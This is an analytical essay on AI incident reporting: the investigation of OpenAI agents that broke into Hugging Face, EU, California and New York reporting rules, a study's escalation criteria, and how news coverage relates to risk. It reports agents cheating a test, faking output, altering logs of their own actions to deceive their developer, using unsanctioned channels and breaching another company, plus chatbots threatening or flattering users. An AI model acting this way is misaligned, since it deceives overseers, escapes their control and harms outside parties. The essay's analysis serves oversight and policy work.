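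A few well-known cases can't show how much publicity matters in general. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how long they took to fix failures after the first internal alert, both for failures that became public and for similar ones that didn't. If they fixed the public failures much faster than equally risky ones that stayed private, embarrassment would be the likely reason.

### What outside investigators could examine

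After OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR argued that companies should log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead the investigations or at least review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions METR thought an investigation should answer. They cover what happened, such as which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive people, and what caused it, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior.

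OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work at its offices over a total of six days, according to METR's statement, which the blog beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. But Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack.

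| METR's question | Did the agreement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and how did their reasoning develop? | Yes, mostly for July 7 to 13 |
| Did the agents collude or try to deceive people? | Yes, for the same period |
| Which safeguards were active? | It excluded how well the safeguards worked |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behavior? | No |
| Would the company's planned fixes address the causes? | No |

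The agreement also excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators looked at almost nothing outside that week in July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims.

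METR had also wanted to know whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answer greatly affects how serious a warning the incident is. Investigators can't tell from old transcripts, so METR asked for access to run the same models in similar situations. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the behavior changes.

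Even this narrow investigation added a lot. Greenblatt reports that agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within a few hours, and that they had deliberately faked output in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the investigators saw were easy to notice and looked like trials. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, which should lower the grade for scheming a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report contained almost none of the models' reasoning, while METR's quoted it. Readers of OpenAI's report had to rely much more on the company's summary of that reasoning.

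The investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was independent in some respects. The investigators took no payment and published unflattering findings, and METR stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those the post disclosed. A commenter on the forum version argued that no other industry would call this independent, because OpenAI could refuse the investigators access next time if it disliked what they wrote. The commenter overstates the case, but the worry about future access is reasonable. It applies less to what the investigators wrote than to what they agreed not to examine, because OpenAI could have turned down a broader request.

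There are reasons to handle these reports internally. Staff can respond within minutes, while METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The logs may contain users' private conversations, and OpenAI says that even its own reviewers work under privacy and security safeguards. An agent's transcript may also include working passwords or describe an unfixed flaw. Outsiders need time to learn a company's systems and may misread a log that an engineer there would understand at once.

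These are strong reasons for the company to handle the first response, but weaker reasons for it to make the final judgment about how serious the episode was. By then, someone can have changed the passwords, fixed the flaw and removed users' names. The Hugging Face investigation showed that a company can give outsiders its agents' raw reasoning within weeks of an attack. Concerns about speed or privacy don't explain why those outsiders couldn't also ask whether the safeguards had worked.

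## When does the law treat an episode as serious?

OpenAI could limit what METR and Redwood Research examined after the Hugging Face attack because it was free to refuse them altogether. Regulators have more power. The European Union and California now make some AI companies report their worst incidents, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
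|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Providers of those models that chose to sign it | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Yes |
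| California's SB 53 | Developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model has a link to New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No |

### Serious incidents in the EU

Both articles of the AI Act use the term "serious incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these results:

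- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss doesn't count, because one of these results must have occurred. But the word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad, so a chatbot's bad advice could qualify even though a person had to act on it.

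In September 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidance on how to apply the definition under Article 73. The draft limits the fundamental-rights category to significant interference on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* notes that unexpected behavior can count as an incident or malfunction. Such behavior is reportable only if it also leads to one of the four results. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

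Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and in July the EU postponed the duties for those systems. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, moved them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported. Provisions that the amendment didn't change began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Article 73 may formally be one of them, but it probably does little until the postponed duties start.

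An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. For the largest chatbots, the important rule is Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has published a form for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

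Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice does. The time starts when a company learns that its model was involved. The code also includes serious security breaches, which are not among the Act's four results. Examples are a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The Hugging Face attack fits the Act's own list poorly, because nobody died and the published accounts describe no lasting destruction. It fits the code's security clause much better. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were responsible, which would have made July 25 the reporting deadline. It did tell the AI Office about the attack. In their commentary *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

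In a second case soon afterwards, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the EU AI Act reaches. The Act may be hard to apply here because it covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026),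 and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was unreleased.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission wouldn't need to ask how many if companies had to report every such incident.

### California's four kinds of incident

People often summarize SB 53 as a law about disasters that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Those numbers apply to only part of it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

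1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

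The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion with no meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

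A single injury is enough under the first and third categories, but the third is hard to apply because the statute doesn't define "loss of control". Only the fourth requires no harm, and it has two conditions that a company can dispute.

Gomez and colleagues write that a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage, but that wording comes from a second definition in the same law, used for protecting whistleblowers. The definition that governs reporting leaves property out of the first category. If a thief used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the developer wouldn't have to report it under that category unless someone was hurt.

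Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as serious depends largely on the fourth category. OpenAI's agents set out to alter the logs of their own actions, which looks like a deceptive technique against the developer. The test was meant to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests of deception may not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the episode didn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the attack to argue for better rules on sharing information.

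Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't request them. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymized summaries once a year. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report, but only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million the year before. A smaller developer of an equally powerful model must also report but doesn't face this fine.

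The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's four categories. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A New York developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room for a slow investigation.

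### Ten incidents and eight criteria

These definitions are useful only if they pick out the right cases. Gomez and colleagues examined this by writing their own set of criteria, based on existing AI laws and on rules in fields such as public health and finance. They started with 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which a grader applies in order:

1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
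2. **Scope.** Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did the system help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights get out, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, the grader assesses them as a group.
5. **Harm.** Has harm occurred in a recognized category, and is it at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
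6. **Spread.** Does containing the harm require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Irreversibility.** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that could affect other systems or countries?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination. "Alert" means countries should share information or offer help. "Discard" means no international response is necessary, even if the incident was tragic.

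In a paper exercise, the researchers applied these criteria to ten incidents. They asked which criterion would have triggered a response, what evidence was available at the time, and how different facts would have changed the result.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Grok's sexualized images | Escalate | Severe as a group |
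| Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe as a group |
| An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer | Alert | Wider risk, but limited harm |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part |
| Israel's reported use of AI to identify military targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
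| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a school shooter | Discard | AI might have exposed the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian influence campaigns with AI-written articles | Escalate | Shared pattern, international spread and lasting damage |
| Pro-Russian websites that planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | The same three reasons |

The ricin case is the most doubtful result. If a chatbot had given real help with the poison, the third criterion would have escalated the case at once. Because the doubt was about credibility, putting the case on hold would have been safer than discarding it.

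### Level 3 in several categories, level 4 in none

The researchers had the most trouble with Grok's images and the psychological harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach level 4 in any.

One reason is that the scale, which comes from MIT's work, describes its levels in measurable terms, so distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity have no obvious place on it. The other reason is that a grader scores each category separately, so several 3s never add up to a 4.

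This makes it hard to see why both cases escalated, since the fifth criterion requires level 4. Gomez and colleagues explain that grouping the individual images and conversations let them judge the total, and elsewhere they rate the images at 4 to 5 in aggregate. They must have judged the total by something other than the written descriptions. Their judgment seems reasonable, but another team applying the same descriptions strictly would have stopped at level 3.

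### What other fields do about missed cases

Gomez and colleagues trace missed cases to four features of current rules, and they look to older industries for remedies.

Most of the legal triggers apply only once harm is confirmed. But a developer may see its model explain how to make a weapon and never learn what the user did next, while the police may find the weapon and never see the conversation. The World Health Organization's rules offer a precedent for acting earlier, since they require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The third criterion's short list of automatic triggers is based on this idea. Gomez and colleagues would reserve such triggers for dangers where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

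Current rules also judge cases one at a time, so a million mild harms can each seem too minor to act on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause. The fourth criterion does the same for AI incidents whose shared cause is a technical fault, a capability or the context. Context needs a narrow definition, because almost any two chatbot incidents have some context in common.

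A third problem is that companies often can't tell whether an episode meets the legal thresholds. OpenAI has a user's messages but not the medical records that would show "serious harm to a person's health". California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easier to check, but they exclude a lot of harm, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm. DORA's thresholds are lower and countable, and include more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

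The fourth problem is standing harm, which has no single event to report. If the law required a report whenever a chatbot was harming somebody's mental health, the largest companies would be reporting all the time, and the reports would soon mean little. Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never stops. They compare losses with a normal level and raise an alarm when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for chatbots, with an alarm when the rate of a harm jumps, rises for a sustained period or crosses a limit.

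For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An alarm set at 0.08% would go off at 640,000. Chance alone would almost never cause that, because random variation in a count of this size is usually under 2,000. But a new version of the detection software could easily set off the alarm, so a regulator would need to know when the company had changed its software.

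A larger weakness is that the alarm treats the starting level as normal. If 560,000 people a week is already too many, a company could stay at that level for years without setting off the alarm. Gomez and colleagues recognize part of this problem and warn that without common definitions, each developer will set its own baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic would do so if they kept counting different things. Regulators would also need regular data, but both companies have so far published only occasional studies.

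Gomez and colleagues also suggest raising the grade when the people affected are especially vulnerable, such as children or users with psychosis. Companies already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but they don't use this information to grade incidents.

### The cost of reporting too much

Each remedy would bring in more reports for someone to read. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September. If the law covered 20,000 of them, one official spending an hour on each would need about ten years. Sidhu and colleagues warn that high volumes of alerts already burden the people who check them inside companies. A&O Shearman raises the related danger of reporting fatigue.

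*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine US industries and finds that one system can rarely both punish companies and help them learn, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer information. US aviation therefore has a separate voluntary system, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. People trust it with reports of their mistakes because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can keep reporters anonymous.

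A purely voluntary system wouldn't be enough for AI. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see most hazards before anyone else and have the least reason to report them. A sensible compromise would be to require reports for a short list of the gravest events and provide a confidential channel for everything else. That would keep automatic triggers rare, as they are in public health.

The stress test can't show how many unnecessary reports its criteria would produce. Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents to cover the main kinds of risk, and most were already notorious. To measure that, they would also have needed a large sample of ordinary incidents. The ten also overlap slightly, because the last two in the table draw on the same entry in the AI Incident Database.

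The study applied its own criteria to the incidents, and its criticism of the EU and California laws comes mainly from comparing the legal texts with those results. The criticism is mostly persuasive, because anyone can check that SB 53 has no rule for adding up small incidents. But the study doesn't measure how many cases either law has missed. It also describes the law as of April 2026, before the EU's postponement and the Hugging Face attack.

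### Where a frightening message would fall

A chatbot with no tools might write "I will ruin you" to someone who wanted help with a refund letter. Under the EU's draft guidance this could be a malfunction, but the company wouldn't have to report it because it leads to none of the four results. California and New York wouldn't require a report either. Their only category that doesn't require confirmed harm covers a model that deceives its developer, and this one threatened a user. Under the eight criteria, the message would be a discard unless it revealed a wider fault. These outcomes would be the same even if ten million people saw a screenshot of the message.

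The table compares that message with more harmful episodes. It is an interpretation of the rules, and regulators or courts may read them differently.

| Episode | Reportable under the EU code? | Reportable in California, and in New York from 2027? | Result under the eight criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat from a chatbot with no tools | No | No | Discard |
| A suicide after a chatbot urged the user to die | Yes, if the reply probably contributed | Only if the reply counts as a loss of control | Probably escalates only as part of a group |
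| Millions of sexualized images of real people | Probably, as a large-scale breach of rights | Probably not, without a death or bodily injury | Escalate |
| Agents that break into another company | Probably, as a security breach | Only if they deceived their developer and showed a greater risk of catastrophe | Probably escalate, for loss of control |

All these rules handle the empty threat well, because none of them depends on how alarming a message sounds. California's rule handles the images much less well. It would probably ignore them because, as with the threat, nobody suffered a bodily injury.

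## Does news coverage follow risk?

None of the reporting laws depends on how frightening a message sounds, but journalists need stories that people will read. Allmendinger and colleagues contrast two harms involving Google from November 2024. Gemini told Vidhay Reddy to die. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, which threatened their income but gave them no shocking message to post.

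### How a case becomes news

Mengesha and colleagues list the steps an event must go through to reach an incident database, and the first four also apply to news. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that an AI system caused it, keep a record, and get that record to a person who will report it.

A shocking chatbot reply passes these steps easily. Reddy noticed the harm at once, knew which product was responsible and had the chat log, which his sister posted on Reddit. Someone whose chatbot has confirmed a delusion may not notice the harm, because they think the chatbot is right.

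Small disadvantages compound over several steps. Suppose a shocking harm has a 90% chance of passing each of the four steps, and a quiet harm has a 50% chance. About 66% of the shocking harms would get through (0.9⁴), but only about 6% of the quiet ones (0.5⁴). Even if the two kinds were equally common, and before any editor chose what to cover, journalists would hear about ten times as many shocking harms as quiet ones.

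Mengesha and colleagues judge that the harms most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and new, clearly involve AI, and have an individual victim who speaks English and is able and willing to complain. One of their examples is a US chatbot that produces a shocking output, which goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. This is almost exactly what happened with Gemini. The harms least likely to be reported are slow, spread over many people and hard to attribute to AI. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected has the money to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

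Lawsuits can bring news coverage to harms that happen in private. The suicides that families blame on ChatGPT followed months of private conversation, and reporters got the chat logs mostly from the families' lawyers. A similar death is less likely to become news if the family never looks at the person's phone or can't find a lawyer.

A dull error can also make news if its result is dramatic. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police then handcuffed the student. Misreading an image is an ordinary mistake for an AI system, but the police response led to both the harm and the news coverage.

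### Dread, novelty and memory

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews psychological research on why some dangers frighten people more than others. Two groups of qualities stood out. The first is dread, which is strongest when a danger seems uncontrollable, fatal or catastrophic. The second is unfamiliarity, when a danger is new, hard to observe or poorly understood. The public rated dangers as riskier the more dread they evoked, while experts' ratings stayed closer to the expected number of deaths.

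A chatbot that threatens its user should rank high on strangeness and on seeming out of control. Flattery ranks low on both because it is pleasant and familiar, and the user feels in charge.

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one set of experiments, students and members of a civic group estimated how often Americans died of 41 causes. They tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and stroke.

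In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain how this happens to a whole society. They argued that scientists, journalists, public agencies and groups of friends amplify or weaken information about a danger as they pass it on. Information tends to be amplified when there is a lot of it, when people dispute it, when it is dramatic, and when it has symbolic meaning. The reports about Sydney had all four features. Many testers posted transcripts, researchers argued over what they meant, the chatbot declared its love for a married man, and a machine with a secret name that wants to be alive is a familiar figure from films.

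The same process can make a danger seem smaller than it is. Kasperson and colleagues' examples are smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses.

They also reject the distinction between a "true" risk that experts measure and a "distorted" one that the public feels, because the public's reaction has consequences of its own. This is a fair point about lawsuits, lost trust and new regulation, but it is less convincing about present risk. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, the number of people injured depends on how many follow the advice, and readers' fear affects that number only if it changes what they do.

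A report from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE (2001), concluded that the amplification theory raises useful questions but doesn't fully explain the media's effects. It found that the public doesn't passively absorb what experts and reporters say, and that the media also respond to concerns people already have. Coverage of hostile chatbots may therefore partly reflect an old fear of hostile machines.

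### What the studies of AI coverage found

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sampled 31,252 English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found negative effects of AI in 12,385 of them and sorted the effects into seven risk categories. An article could count in several categories.

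The share of articles about social, economic and environmental risks ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa. The share about deliberate misuse ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. These differences don't prove that coverage fails to follow risk, because countries may face different risks. Newspapers in a country with high unemployment, for example, have good reason to write more about jobs.

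Human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI and using it unsafely, received the least coverage in the full sample, at 9.3% of articles. This category would include a case in which someone stopped taking medication because a chatbot approved. The low figure fits the idea that quiet harms get less attention, but the sample ended before the first lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide, so the share has probably risen since. The language model also identified this category least accurately, and the sample excluded articles behind paywalls.

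In the US, coverage also varied with outlets' political leaning: 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-leaning ones. The two groups often covered different kinds of incidents within that category. Right-leaning outlets wrote about Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about lending software that turned down applicants of color, and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because of a facial recognition error. Because the category includes both a historically wrong picture and a wrongful arrest, its share of coverage is a very poor measure of severity.

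*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sampled news coverage from 27 countries and found that existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. This contradicts the popular complaint that reporters write mostly about machines destroying humanity. But the tone of coverage did change after ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found many more words of warning, and more references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no explanation of who was in danger or from what.

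The subjects that attract coverage also change over time. An analysis on the AI Incident Database's website found that robots were among the most heavily reported subjects from 2015 to 2018 and that coverage of them then fell sharply. The security robot that fell into a fountain, an accident that drew 29 reports, dates from those years. The same accident might get less attention today because people are used to robots, even though it would be no less dangerous. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some gained share of coverage while others lost it. A theme's falling share doesn't mean that the problem is shrinking, because the number of reports can rise while the share falls.

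All these studies measured how much the press wrote about a subject, but not whether the worst episodes within that subject got the most coverage.

### Why a count of reports is a poor measure

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and decided not to measure attention by the number of reports attached to each incident. The incidents had between 1 and 58 reports each, but often one energetic volunteer had submitted most of an incident's reports. One such volunteer said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or they ran out of time.

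According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had made 84% of the database's submissions (4,932 of 5,866). A low count may mean only that those people were busy that week, which would explain why the Gemini reply had just two reports despite going viral.

The OECD's monitor collects articles automatically, so it avoids this problem but has others. It groups articles over four days, so a story that lasts longer can become several entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Most of the apparent tenfold rise therefore came from more writing about the subject. They separately estimated that chatbots gave about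 4 million such replies in 2025.

Conversely, the monitor has only one entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for the nearly 700 incidents that researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience collected from X. The entry lists 15 articles, seven of them in Greek, so it is very unlikely to be a balanced sample of the world's coverage. The software labeled 14 of the articles as incidents and one as a hazard, although all 15 reported the same study.

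### Six cases compared

Without a reliable count of coverage, the best available measure is a rough judgment of how long a story stayed in the news. The table lists this judgment alongside four properties of six well-known cases.

| Case | Time in the news | What the system could do | Reach | How long it went on | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney's threats | Weeks | Search and write text | Early testers | Days, before Microsoft limited chats | Small |
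| Gemini's "please die" | About a week | Write text | One known user | One conversation | Small |
| Moltbook | Weeks | Run commands on many owners' computers | 1.5 million login tokens exposed | Days | Exposed data |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Weeks | Mainly write text | Up to 500 million weekly users | About five days | Unknown |
| Grok's sexualized images | Months | Publish pictures on X | Perhaps 3 million images | More than two weeks | Large |
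| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Months | Run code and reach the internet | One outside company and part of OpenAI's network | About two months, from the first messages | Stolen data and passwords |

The incidents rank in roughly the same order by coverage as by duration and realized harm. Grok's images and the Hugging Face attack went on longest, did serious damage, and stayed in the news longest. The Gemini reply did little damage as far as is known, and the story soon faded.

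Coverage corresponds less closely to what the systems could do. Sydney stayed in the news about as long as Moltbook, but Sydney could only search and write, while many of Moltbook's agents could run commands. Coverage corresponds least to how many people a system could reach. GPT-4o's flattery could have affected hundreds of millions of people, but it got roughly as much attention as a chatbot that only early testers could use.

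The table also doesn't show when the coverage began. Reporters were writing about Sydney before its threats had done much harm, but the public heard about OpenAI's agents only after the break-in. The months of coverage that followed may have led to better rules, but they came too late to help Hugging Face.

Even when the press covers a serious case, it may focus on the least serious part, such as Moltbook's manifesto or what coding agents wrote after deleting a database.

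Six hand-picked cases can't establish a correlation between news coverage and risk. Replacing Grok's images with the lost traffic in Turkey would probably weaken the match, because that harm was large and there was nothing to photograph. The match would improve if Grok's antisemitic posts replaced GPT-4o's flattery. All six cases also became news, so the table leaves out any dangerous failures that reporters missed. The columns aren't independent either. Governments reacted to Grok's images partly because of the coverage, and their reactions then led to more coverage.

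### Has anyone tested this directly?

There appears to be no published study that compares how much coverage individual AI incidents received with an independent grade of their severity.

*Social amplification of risk*, the nearest equivalent study, covers dangers other than chatbots. Prompted by the disposal of radioactive and other hazardous waste, it used a database of 128 hazard events to examine how physical consequences, media coverage and public perception contributed to each event's social and economic effects. Amplification changed those effects substantially, but it was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks and events. If chatbots are similar, news coverage is related to the characteristics of each incident but doesn't simply follow the damage.

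Researchers could study AI incidents by drawing a random sample of failures from companies' logs, having people who hadn't seen any coverage grade their severity, and counting the articles about each one in a news archive over a fixed period. The sample would have to come from logs because every incident in a news-based database has already been reported. The graders would need evidence other than news articles, so that the length of the coverage couldn't affect their grades. Most logged failures would have no articles, so the researchers would have to sample a great many or deliberately include more of the severe ones.

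### In defense of vivid stories

Frightening transcripts are fairly easy to check. Reporters had some of the hostile conversations with Sydney themselves, and anyone could open the Gemini conversation online. But outside investigators could check what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face only with the company's permission.

Vivid stories have also led to quick changes, such as Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing's conversations. Allmendinger and colleagues cite two broader examples of publicity reducing harm. Injuries at US mines fell after companies had to include safety records in their financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. Both examples involved figures, so they are stronger evidence for publicity in general than for shocking anecdotes.

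Richards and colleagues found that editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, but only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. Those five expressed an intention to learn but said almost nothing about what the company had learned or would change. One was Microsoft's 2016 post about its chatbot Tay, published seven years before the company launched Sydney. The five are probably an undercount, because the tags depend on what volunteers submit.

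A news story can prompt people to act even when no company is known to be responsible. In 2023, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of them were circulating among students. Police recovered no images, but parents organized, the principal promised to teach students about the misuse of AI, and lawmakers called for new laws. Among incidents with tagged responses, 29% had no known developer or operator, compared with about 9% of the whole database. Richards and colleagues suggest that people pushed for action because they had nobody to hold responsible.

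The best defense of coverage that doesn't follow risk is what Kasperson and colleagues call "signal value". A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because everyone understands trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor causes a great deal if people take it to mean that the operators don't understand the reactor. Signal value is close to warning value, and the public's reasoning is often sound. Sydney hurt hardly anyone, but it showed that a large company could launch a chatbot without knowing how it would behave.

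People can misread a signal, though. Moltbook's manifesto looked like evidence of what agents want until Ning Li found signs that people had steered many of the site's most viral posts.

### What vivid stories cost

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. Kasperson and colleagues point out that shutting down and starting up are the riskiest stages of running a reactor, so some of these checks may have increased the danger.

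Public alarm can also influence the experts who are supposed to correct it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing EDB, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and water because the public was worried about them, although it knew that people also breathed in a good deal of EDB from leaded gasoline. Politicians and reporters then heard only about the food and water.

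An AI company could do the same. After a frightening screenshot, engineers might train a model to stop writing threats, which would give the company an improvement to announce. But users could end up worse off if those engineers would otherwise have tested whether the model encourages delusions. There is little public evidence of how often this happens, because companies rarely publish what they postponed.

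A scare about one product can put people off similar products that don't have the same problem. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or in the 1980s, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%. People also ate less of the French version, though its producers had expected to benefit. Someone who reads about Gemini telling a student to die might likewise give up a different chatbot that was helping them.

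The opposite danger is fatigue. Readers who keep seeing reports of threatening chatbots that injure nobody may stop paying attention before a dangerous one appears. Vague warnings about "AI risks" probably make this worse because they give readers nothing to check. Reporters can help by saying what the system could do, as Roose did with Sydney. Fatigue is plausible but hard to demonstrate. The HSE report found that people draw on several sources and their own experience, which suggests that many readers can tell one scare from another.
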